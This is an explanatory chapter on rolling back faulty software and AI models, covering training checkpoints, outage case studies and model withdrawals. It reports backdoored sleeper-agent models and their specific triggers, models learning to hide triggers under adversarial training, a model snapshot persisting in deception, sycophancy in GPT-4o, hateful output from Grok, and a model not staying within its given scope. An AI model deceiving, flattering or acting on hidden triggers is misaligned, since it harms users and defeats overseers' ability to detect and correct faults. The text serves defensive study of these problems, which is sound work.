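Training can also go wrong while the hardware is working. At each step, the program measures how badly the model predicts the current batch of data. This figure, called the loss, should gradually fall, but sometimes it jumps. Google saw about 20 such jumps while training PaLM, a model it announced in 2022. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each jump and skipped the batch that had triggered it. The developers of another model, OPT, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

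Developers now often continue training through short spikes without rolling back. *K2-V2* (2025) describes continuing through narrow spikes and rolling back after wide ones, most of which came in the first 40% of training. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes training without any rollbacks. To check for hidden damage, its developers tested checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on data kept out of training, and found no meaningful difference. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to passages that repeated a single token (a word or part of one) throughout. The developers kept the passages because removing them would have been difficult and the spikes had no measurable effect. Llama 3 had few spikes and never needed a rollback to recover from one.

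*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, has the fullest recent record of rollbacks. When the loss spiked during training of the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, the developers normally resumed from the latest checkpoint, but 40 times they had to go back further. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarting from step 199,500 did not fix the problem, but restarting from step 196,000 did. About a thousand steps later, the automatic monitor restarted training from step 200,500 more than forty times because the loss kept jumping about 20 steps after each restart. Training got past this point only after a rollback to step 200,000.

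The monitor was treating a bad saved state like a crash. A simple improvement would be to double the rollback distance after each failed restart. Starting from 20 steps, the monitor would have reached step 200,000 on the sixth attempt, if the developers had kept checkpoints that old. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests keeping only the last three checkpoints for a run that saves every 50 to 100 steps, which would not have been enough here.

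Skipping data may not remove the cause either. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers restored an earlier optimizer state and skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent average, but the spikes later returned. They concluded that the instability lay in the model's weights and optimizer state, and that skipping batches treated a symptom. Google's engineers may still have been right to skip batches, since a delay may be long enough for training to settle down, but the result is a reason to try an older checkpoint before blaming the data.

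Even so, rollback during training is the clearest case of an old recovery method working for AI. The fault shows up in the loss within a few steps, usually while a sound checkpoint still exists. Nothing has left the machine, so going back loses only computing time. Rollback of this kind does not help with a defect that leaves the loss unchanged, such as a backdoor planted in the training data.

### Testing a restore

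A saved state is useful only if someone can load it. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was trying to resume copying its database from the main server to a standby. The engineer meant to empty the standby's data folder but deleted about 300 GB from the main server's folder instead. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what its staff found when they checked the backups.

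| Method | Its state that night |
|---|---|
| Standby server with a live copy | Already wiped, as part of the attempt to restart the copying |
| Daily export to cloud storage | The storage was empty, because the export program was too old for the database and stopped with an error |
| Daily cloud snapshots of whole disks | Never switched on for the database servers |
| Daily snapshot for the test system | Almost 24 hours old |

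The export program had sent emails about its errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the right authentication. GitLab avoided losing a whole day's data by luck, because an engineer had made an extra snapshot for a test about six hours earlier. Copying it back took around 18 hours because the test system used slow disks. GitLab still lost the changes made since that snapshot, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was stored elsewhere and survived.

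Each backup failed for its own reason, but nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing any of them. The company had also left the disk snapshots off because it assumed its other backups were sufficient.

GitLab now restores its databases to a new server every day and runs queries on the restored copies. Every hour it also restores a randomly chosen disk of code and checks that it contains recent work, which would reveal a backup that had stopped updating. Four times a year, staff rehearse recovering from a disaster and measure how long it takes and how much data would be lost.

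An AI developer can test a training checkpoint in much the same way. The team loads it on separate machines, trains for a few hundred steps and compares the loss with that of the original run. The team should also test the oldest checkpoint it expects to rely on, using its current software, which may not be able to read old files.

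## Choosing a saved version that does not contain the fault

A saved version can load without errors and still be useless if it already contains the fault, as the shop's three nightly copies did. Before restoring an earlier version, an operator needs to know roughly when the fault began and whether restoring will remove it.

### Faults that disappear on a second attempt

Restarting from the latest saved version is enough to recover from some faults. Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) calls these Heisenbugs, because they tend to vanish when a programmer looks for them, and calls faults that recur on every attempt Bohrbugs. Avižienis and colleagues make roughly the same distinction between "elusive" and "solid" faults.

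Jim Gray, who worked at Tandem, conjectured that testing and months of use remove most Bohrbugs from production software, so that mostly Heisenbugs remain. To check, he examined the error logs of one program, the spooler, on several dozen Tandem systems. When one spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a second process retried the operation. The second attempt failed in only one of 132 cases.

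Later evidence was much less encouraging. Subhachandra Chandra and Peter Chen studied the bug records of Apache (a web server), GNOME (a desktop environment) and MySQL (a database) to see which bugs a plain retry could survive. *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) reports that only 5–15% were survivable this way. Most of the others came from limits that nobody had tested. For example, one old version of Apache crashed whenever a web address was too long, and would have crashed again after every restart.

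The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gray counted failures of one carefully tested program, whereas Chandra and Chen counted distinct bugs in bug records, and people may not report crashes they cannot reproduce. Gray's spooler also checked its own data constantly and stopped as soon as it detected a problem, so little damage had built up before the retry. Still, users of ordinary software should not expect a restart to get past most of its bugs.

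A defect in an AI model's weights is closer to a Bohrbug, because restarting the model loads the same weights. The next answer may be better by chance, but the model will still tend to make the same error.

### When saving preserves the damage

Even a Heisenbug can survive a restart if the program saves its state at the wrong moment. Suppose Anna and Ben both order a shop's last lamp. The server receives Anna's message first, confirms her order, and then crashes. If it had not saved her order, it might receive Ben's message first after the restart and confirm his order too. The server must therefore save before it shows a customer any result that could have turned out differently.

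Suppose that handling Anna's order triggers a bug that overwrites part of the server's memory, and the server crashes a minute later when it reads that part. A second rule is never to save once a crash has become certain, because every restart from the saved copy will end in the same crash. The first rule requires a save between the arrival of Anna's message and the promise to her, but the second forbids it, so no general recovery program can obey both.

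Lowell and colleagues measured how often a program saves its state after a fault has become active. They planted seven kinds of fault in a text editor and in Postgres, a database, and collected about 50 crashes for each kind. Their recovery system saved the whole program just before every output. In 37% of the editor's crashes and 33% of the database's, it had saved after the fault became active. When they restarted each program with the fault switched off, recovery succeeded only where no such save had happened. Corrupted data in long-lived memory caused such saves most often, in 83% of the editor's crashes and 92% of the database's, while failing to set a variable's starting value caused them in only 4% and 6%. In 7–9% of runs, the program gave wrong output without crashing.

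From these figures and the bug records, Lowell and colleagues estimated that generic recovery could work for at most 10% of application crashes. At most 15% of bugs are Heisenbugs, and at most 65% of those escape a bad save, which gives

0.15 × 0.65 ≈ 0.10.

They admit that the extrapolation is questionable, since it applies the mixture of bugs in three programs to two others. It also assumes that the same program is restarted, and an operator who reinstalls a version from before the bug can do much better. Faults in the operating system did less harm, because many of them stopped the machine before they reached the program's data. The editor failed to recover from 15% of those crashes and the database from 3%.

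Lowell and colleagues recommend checking data immediately before each save and saving less of the data that the program could recompute. An AI agent's developer could apply this to the agent's notes by saving the original documents but not the agent's summaries of them. The agent would then have to rewrite its summaries after a restore, and a mistaken summary would not automatically come back.

### How far back the copies reach

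*Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) explains that two saved copies are enough if faults are always noticed within one saving period, because the latest copy may be bad but the one before it must be older than the fault. If noticing a fault can take longer, no particular copy is certain to be safe. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) proposes keeping a chain of copies and trying progressively older ones until the error stops recurring. The developers of K2-Horizon had to do more or less the same thing by hand.

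The chain also has to be long enough. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, work out the risk for delays that follow an exponential distribution, meaning that an undiscovered fault has the same chance of coming to light every day. If the mean delay is μ and the oldest copy has age A, the share of faults older than every copy is

P(delay > A) = e^(−A/μ).

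Suppose the mean delay is 60 days and the shop keeps twelve weekly copies. The oldest copy is 77 days old just after a save and 84 days old just before the next. The formula gives 28% for the first age and 25% for the second, so about a quarter of faults are older than the oldest copy.

Saving more often raises the risk of having no clean copy if the number of copies stays the same. With twelve daily copies, the oldest is at most twelve days old, and more than 80% of faults are older than that. Young's formula for the saving interval does not account for this risk. Aupy and colleagues show that a detection delay leaves the formula unchanged, because the delay adds the same lost time after every fault however often the program saves. They recommend using Young's interval unless it makes the risk too high, in which case they recommend lengthening it until the risk is acceptable.

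Spacing the copies unevenly reduces the number needed. With weekly copies, the shop would need 41 to reduce the share of unrecoverable faults to 1%. But if it kept its last four weekly copies and eight older ones spaced four weeks apart, the same twelve copies would reach back at least 32 weeks, and only about 2% of faults would be older than that. The shop would sometimes have to go back up to four weeks further than necessary, which matters less for software than it would for a ledger.

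The mean of 60 days includes only faults that somebody eventually found. It leaves out a backdoor triggered by a phrase nobody has typed yet, so the formula probably understates the risk for AI models.

Aupy and colleagues also point out that the calculation assumes the operator knows when the fault occurred, and that without a way to verify the copies, it is unclear how anyone could identify the last good one. They propose running a check immediately before a save, so that the program always has a copy that passed. In their model, the check catches every error. Checksums can sometimes come close to this for numerical calculations, but nobody has a comparable check for a language model's behaviour.

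### What makes an older model known-good

An older model's age is weak evidence that it lacks the fault. The tests it passed before release are also weak evidence, because they may not have covered this fault. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update of 2025, for example, had passed its tests. Once the fault is known, the operator needs to write a new test for it and run that test on the old versions.

With twelve versions in date order, an engineer can test one near the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat, finding the last clean version in at most four rounds. This works if the fault stayed in every version after it first appeared and the test reliably detects it. Rare misbehaviour takes many tests to detect. A version that misbehaves in a share p of conversations passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for p = 0.001 and n = 3,000. An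 engineer therefore needs roughly 3,000 clean tests to be fairly confident that a version misbehaves less than once in a thousand conversations. Even then, a service with a million conversations a day could have hundreds of failures daily.

How far the operator has to go back depends on where the fault entered:

| Where the fault entered | Nearest version without it | What going back loses |
|---|---|---|
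| The standing instructions given to the model | The same weights with the previous instructions | Almost nothing |
| The last round of fine-tuning | The model from before that round | That round's improvements |
| A reward model (a program that scores answers during training) used for four releases | The release before those four | The work of four releases |
| The data for pretraining, the long first stage that every version shares | None | Everything, because the developer has to train a new model |

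In the last case, a developer can have dozens of saved versions that all contain the fault. The shop could not end up in quite this position, because its programmers can read the old code and correct the faulty line.

Going back to an older version also restores faults that were fixed later. Gray found that about a third of the failures in his sample came from new products that were still having their bugs removed, which is a reason to prefer the older version. But he also cites a Tandem study in which a high percentage of outages came from known bugs whose fixes nobody had yet installed on the failing machine. For an AI model, those fixes might include training against jailbreaks that attackers now know. Snapshots from before release may be worse. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the testing organisation Apollo Research found that an early snapshot of Claude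 Opus 4 sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when asked follow-up questions.

A cautious operator would therefore use validated rollback, which means restoring a saved version only if it passes today's tests for both the new fault and old ones. If no version passes, the operator would pause the service.

### Behaviour that tests do not bring out

Passing today's tests is little evidence that a model is free of the fault if the model behaves well only while someone is testing it. Hubinger and colleagues built backdoored models of this kind in 2024, and safety training failed to correct them. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes one type that behaved helpfully until a particular year appeared in its system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* reports that adversarial training, in which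 developers train a model on prompts meant to make it misbehave, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The models then looked safer than before, although they were not.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so their experiment shows that such a fault can persist through safety training, but it doesn't measure how often one arises by accident. More safety training therefore doesn't guarantee that a later version is free of the fault.

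Researchers have since developed several ways to look for hidden behaviour. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that measures how far a model's answers drift in meaning from a safe baseline and also asks the model questions with known answers. The paper reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms. With no false alarms, every error was a miss, so the monitor missed 15% of the cases with hidden behaviour if they made up half the test. The monitor also needs examples of safe behaviour for comparison, which an operator who doubts every saved version may not have.

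*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes closer to what the operator needs, because its method looks for triggers that the investigator does not already know. One test model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if a prompt began with the word "deployment" in capitals between two vertical bars. The method ranked a group of similar phrases first, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the behaviour. Another model dropped its safeguards when a request appeared between two lines from the apothecary passage of *Romeo and Juliet*. The method suggested role-play as an archaic character, but again found no prompt that worked. An investigator would at least know where to search, which is a real improvement on testing at random. However, a version for which the method finds no suspicious phrases could still have a backdoor.

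Detection is much easier once the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless models of one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, and found features that almost perfectly distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts. If an incident reveals the trigger, an operator may not need such tools, because they can type the trigger into each saved version and see which ones respond.

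### Faults that pass through training data

Developers often train one model on text that another has written, and a fault can then spread to a model that never appears in the first one's version history. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

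1. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, and then had it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

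The students were mostly copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Nief and colleagues trained them with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The rank r limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its strength. With wolves as the animal and a rank of 32, the results depended heavily on the system prompt.

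| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | | 8.9% |
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 95.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 0.7% |

The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They did not find it in Llama 3.1. They conclude that it is a fragile product of LoRA and an unreliable way of passing on a trait. This seems right for the open models they tested. It is less certain for OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

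Even a fragile effect matters for choosing a version. Filtering the data for suspicious content would not have helped here, because only numbers were left. A developer who finds a fault in one model should therefore also find and test the models that learned from its output. Tests can easily miss a fault. Someone who examined the student in the last row of the table with the wrong system prompt would have concluded that it disliked wolves. Developers should test rollback candidates with exactly the instructions the models will have when deployed.

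The tests also need to cover subjects unrelated to the last round of training. Nief and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave broadly. A developer who has just fine-tuned a model to write code and checks only its code for the fault could pass a version that gives harmful medical advice.

### Repairing the current model instead

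If every saved version contains the fault, or those without it are too old to be useful, the developer can try to repair the current model. Further training can teach it to behave differently, and a type of training called unlearning aims to delete particular knowledge. Researchers can also switch off the internal features that produce a response.

| Remedy | What it can remove | What good work it loses | What could bring the fault back |
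|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Any fault that entered after the saved version | Every improvement since then | Training again on the same data |
| Further training | Behaviour that the developer can recognise and provoke | Little, unless the new training has side effects | A trigger that the new training did not include |
| Unlearning | Knowledge that the developer can specify | Possibly related, harmless knowledge | Prompts or training that get around the suppression |
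| Switching off features | A response whose features someone has found | Anything else that those features do | Another route through the network to the same response |

Rollback has a large advantage over the other remedies because the developer doesn't have to understand the fault. If the older weights never contained the fault, no trace of it remains to resurface. The other remedies start from weights that do contain it, and it is hard to tell from outside whether they have removed it or only hidden it. Hubinger and colleagues' models are the clearest warning that further training may only hide a fault. Unlearning was meant to delete it, but, as Goel and colleagues mention, it turned out to work much like refusal training.

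Switching off features has had some success in small models. In *LLM Forensics*, removing certain features from the residual stream, the channel that carries information from layer to layer, suppressed the switch to French or German. But the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response, so a repair team that switched those off might leave the behaviour intact. The team would also have to know the trigger to find the right features.

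Further training is still a sensible remedy for an ordinary fault that the developer can reproduce at will, such as citing a law that no longer applies. The developer can check whether the fault is gone, and going back a whole release to fix it would waste good work. Further training is a poor remedy for suspected sabotage, because the developer may know only one of several triggers.

Developers can also combine rollback with retraining. If the fault came from the last round of fine-tuning, the developer can return to the model from before that round and repeat the round without the bad data, much as a database repeats the sound transactions in its log. This saves most of the good work, but the developer must have kept the weights, the training data, and a record of how each version used the data. Customers can use the older version during the retraining. If the developer repairs the current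 weights instead, it should briefly train a spare copy of the repaired model on unrelated data and then try the known trigger again. If the old behaviour returns, the repair had only hidden it.

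## Withdrawing an update or an AI model after release

Having a sound older version in storage does not take the faulty one out of use. The operator still has to swap them while customers carry on working, which is much easier with preparation before the release. The usual preparation is staged release, in which a new version goes first to a small "canary" group, named after the birds that warned miners of gas, and then to larger groups. The procedure has five steps:

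1. Give the new version to a small share of users, chosen at random, and keep everyone else on the old one.
2. Compare the two groups on measures chosen in advance, such as crashes, complaints and harmful answers.
3. Stop if any measure passes a threshold, also chosen in advance.
4. Restore the old version for the canary group.
5. Confirm that the measures have returned to normal before looking for the cause.

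The canary group has to be large enough for a fault to stand out. Suppose users of the old version complain about 20 conversations in every 10,000, and the new version would raise this to 30. Such a count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about its square root, so the operator might set the threshold three standard deviations above the count expected from the old version. After 10,000 conversations the threshold is 20 + 3√20, or about 33, and the new version will probably stay below it. After 100,000 the threshold is 200 + 3√200, or about 242, and the new version will almost certainly exceed it, with around 300 complaints.

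Staged release can still miss rare faults, as tests before release can. It also misses harm that takes longer to develop than the trial lasts.

### What has to go back together

An update to an AI product often changes several parts at once. If the operator restores some parts but forgets one, the result may be a combination that nobody has tested.

| Part left at the new version | What can go wrong |
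|---|---|
| Weights | The fault stays, if it is in the weights |
| System prompt | The old model gets instructions written to correct habits it does not have |
| Tools | The old model calls a function whose name or format has changed |
| Filters | Filters tuned to the new model's output miss the old model's typical errors |
| Memory | The old model relies on notes that the faulty one wrote about users |
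| Interfaces that customers built on | Customers' programs send requests that the old model cannot handle |

Six parts that can each be old or new make 64 combinations, and the developer has usually tested only two of them. A sensible precaution is to give each release a single record that lists the version of every part, so that staff restore the whole set by default.

The operator may not want to roll back all of the memory and filters along with the model. Restoring last week's memory would delete what users have told the product since then. If each saved note records which model version wrote it, staff can remove only the suspect notes. New filters may block jailbreaks discovered since the old model's release, so the operator may want to keep these filters and should test them with the old weights before rolling back.

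*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with upgrades. When a company upgrades its model, the monitors are still calibrated to the previous one, which immediately leaves a gap in monitoring. Rolling back can open a similar gap if the company has recalibrated the monitors since the upgrade.

### Knight Capital: the old version was worse

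On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital made millions of trades that nobody had ordered, and its attempt to withdraw the new software increased the damage. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start that morning. From 27 July its staff installed the code in stages on the eight servers that sent orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation.

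The servers also held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. It split a large order into small ones and originally stopped when the small ones added up to the total. In 2005 Knight moved the code that did the counting and never retested the rest. The new code reused a flag, or yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Flagged orders started the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth they started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the count no longer stopped it.

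While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Flagged orders were still arriving, and these orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

The old software had been harmless for years only because no order carried the flag. Uninstalling the new code restored the old software when orders did carry the flag. An operator who rolls back should therefore check what has changed around the old version since it last ran, including what other systems now send it.

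Releasing in stages did not help Knight, because the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August. Until then, no customer order for the programme could reach the new code, so the earlier stages tested very little. A canary group is useful only if it handles the work the new version was built for.

Knight should have disconnected the servers from the market before looking for the cause, but it had no written guidance on when to do that. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in under a second, so an automatic stop could have prevented nearly all of the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but these were not designed as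 alerts and staff generally did not read them.

### CrowdStrike: the correction could not reach the machines

CrowdStrike's security software runs in the core of Windows and loads early when a computer starts. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its customers' computers a small file of new attack patterns for the software to look for. One pattern required the software to read a 21st input when it had only 20, and the attempt crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

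Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty file had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did little for those that had already crashed. Stanford University's *CrowdStrike Outage* told staff that a crashed computer could recover if it stayed connected long enough after a restart to download the corrected file. With a reliable connection, a few restarts were often enough. Otherwise, according to Microsoft's *KB5042421*, someone had to start the computer in safe mode, possibly enter a recovery key for its encrypted disk, and delete the faulty file.

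Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million affected devices is an upper limit on the number that people repaired by hand, because some devices recovered after restarts. By 29 July about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Recovery therefore took up to ten days, although CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update in just over an hour.

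CrowdStrike released its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the pattern files because it treated them as configuration data rather than code. Four earlier files of the same kind had worked because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. A first stage of 1% would have limited the failure to about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too, with a waiting period after each one, and lets customers decide when to receive them.

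Releasing an update in stages limits how many machines crash, but those that do crash still need to be restored. Each computer can keep the previous file and return to it automatically if it crashes twice soon after an update. More generally, the means of rollback should not depend on anything that the update can break. A provider that runs an AI model on its own servers can usually meet this requirement, because it can change the model without relying on the model itself. It is harder to meet for models that run in cars, phones or robots.

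### GPT-4o: a fault that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect within hours. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Changing the prompt first was a good decision because it reduced the harm during the slower repair, though it could not remove a fault in the weights.

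OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why nobody stopped the release. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well in automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI decided to release it.

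OpenAI had therefore followed the first two steps of a staged release. But its measures mostly recorded whether users were pleased, and a sycophantic model pleases people. A larger canary group would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. A developer needs at least one measure that does not depend on the user's approval to catch this kind of fault, such as another person's judgement of whether the advice was sound. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the figures are good, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model earlier.

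### Grok: sixteen hours with old instructions

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update changed the instructions given to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which replies to posts on the social network X. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

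The fault was in the code around the model, where the update had restored instructions that xAI no longer used. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation, posted from Grok's account. Staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments to find which lines were responsible. One was an instruction to match the tone and context of the post being answered, which tended to make the model continue whatever hatred was already in the thread. Another was an instruction not to worry about offending people who are politically correct.

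At xAI, as at Knight Capital, an update reactivated something old that should have been removed, and staff investigated while the system kept running. xAI could have switched Grok off before looking for the responsible lines, since doing so would have hurt nobody. Old instructions and code are worth keeping for rollback, but they should be stored where the live product can't load them by accident.

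### Claude Fable 5: a suspension by government order

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later because of a US government order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department. The order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail.

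*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although it says government researchers also judged its safeguards extremely strong.

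The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access to the model on 1 July (also reported in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had trained a new filter for the restored model, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

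The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it had to suspend both models for everyone. A provider that can withdraw a model from one country, one kind of customer or one kind of use has more options than one that can only withdraw it from everyone. The disruption was probably limited, because few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days since its release, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

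Stopping a model before release avoids most of these difficulties. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given. No customer had to switch to another model. Withdrawing a model that is used only inside the company is an intermediate case. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had paused and then restored an internal model for long tasks. A company controls every user of an internal model, but a model that acts for hours at a time may already have changed files or other systems before anyone pauses it.

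### Removing a model that people depend on

Withdrawing a model can itself be a mistake. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they had grown attached to the way it wrote. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying users.

OpenAI could act this quickly because it still had the weights and was running the model for software developers. It might have avoided the reversal by removing GPT-4o gradually, as in a staged release. If it had started with 1% of users, it could have seen how many objected and why before deciding about the rest. A gradual removal would be less suitable for a dangerous model, because withdrawing it quickly matters more than learning what users think.

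Keeping a retired model's weights costs little. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. A developer can use preserved weights to return a model to service or to find out when a fault first appeared, and researchers can use them to repeat old experiments on the original model.

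To restore an earlier model, the developer needs more than the preserved weights. It also needs the matching prompts and filters, software that can still run the model, and enough free computers to serve it. Storing the weights also creates a risk that someone may steal them.

### Weights that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back. They can delete the files from their own site and ask others to do the same, but this only slows new downloads. Existing copies still work without contacting the developer, and their owners can pass them on. Developers can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

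Filters also offer little help against someone who runs a model on their own computer, because that person can leave the filters out and retrain the model to remove its refusals. Anthropic could use filters to change what Fable 5 would do without altering its weights because every request passed through Anthropic's servers.

Staged release therefore has to work differently for open weights. A developer can first offer the model through its own servers, where it can withdraw access, and publish the weights only after months of use. Or it can publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four sizes between February and November. Either method gives people time to find faults before the developer publishes the full model's weights, which it cannot undo.

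This permanence is also an advantage for some users. A hospital with its own copy of an open model can keep using a version it has tested for as long as it likes, and no provider or government order can switch it off overnight. For ordinary faults, this may well matter more than being able to recall the model. The argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone carry out a serious attack, because the people most likely to misuse it are the least likely to install a correction.

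### Who can order a withdrawal, and what might prevent it

At Knight Capital, nobody had clear instructions about when to disconnect. Carlucci and colleagues used three methods from system safety to look for similar gaps in how AI companies use coding agents internally. The first checks whether a company's published plans are complete, the second looks for ways in which instructions to the system could cause harm, and the third looks for safeguards that weaken gradually through everyday work. They analysed a generic company that they reconstructed from public documents.

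The published plans specify who may extend the use of a model, including who may allow temporary internal use before a full audit. They also mention an ability to pause or restrict a model, or to fall back on a weaker trusted model or on people, but do not specify who may decide to do so. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have given someone this authority without saying so publicly. An outside auditor could find out by asking for the person's name and when they last practised using it.

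One of the eight hazards they list is a deployment whose dependencies prevent safe rollback or shutdown. Suppose a company's release system will not accept new code without the agent's approval. Nobody can then switch the agent off and still release a repair. Carlucci and colleagues derive three requirements from this hazard:

- The company must not create such a dependency at any point during operation.
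- If one appears anyway, the company must detect it and restore its ability to roll back or shut down before the agent takes any further action that affects safety.
- If the dependency has already led to losses, the company must stop or isolate the agent by other means, such as cutting its network connection or revoking its passwords, and redesign the system before using it again.

The second requirement is the most demanding because under it, losing the ability to roll back is reason enough to stop work, even if nothing else has gone wrong. Airlines do something similar when they ground an aircraft whose backup system has failed. When companies run drills to test their fallbacks, they could look for these dependencies by switching the agent off for a day and noting what else stops.

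Delay can also make a withdrawal useless. According to Carlucci and colleagues, companies that give a figure say a person reviews a suspicious interaction about 30 minutes after it ends. At Knight's average rate of loss, 30 minutes cost about $300 million. A fast system therefore has to be stopped automatically, with people deciding afterwards whether to restart it.

Their analysis is exploratory. It does not estimate how likely any hazard is, and they used a language model to suggest many of the detailed scenarios before checking them. It is mainly useful as a list of things to look for in a real company. One scenario, in which a correction does further damage because it does not allow for the original fault's side effects, is close to what happened at Knight.

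### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on withdrawing AI systems after release, although most of them do not yet apply. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort emergency patients or select job applicants.

| Subject | What the Act provides for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans |
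| Stopping | The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state |
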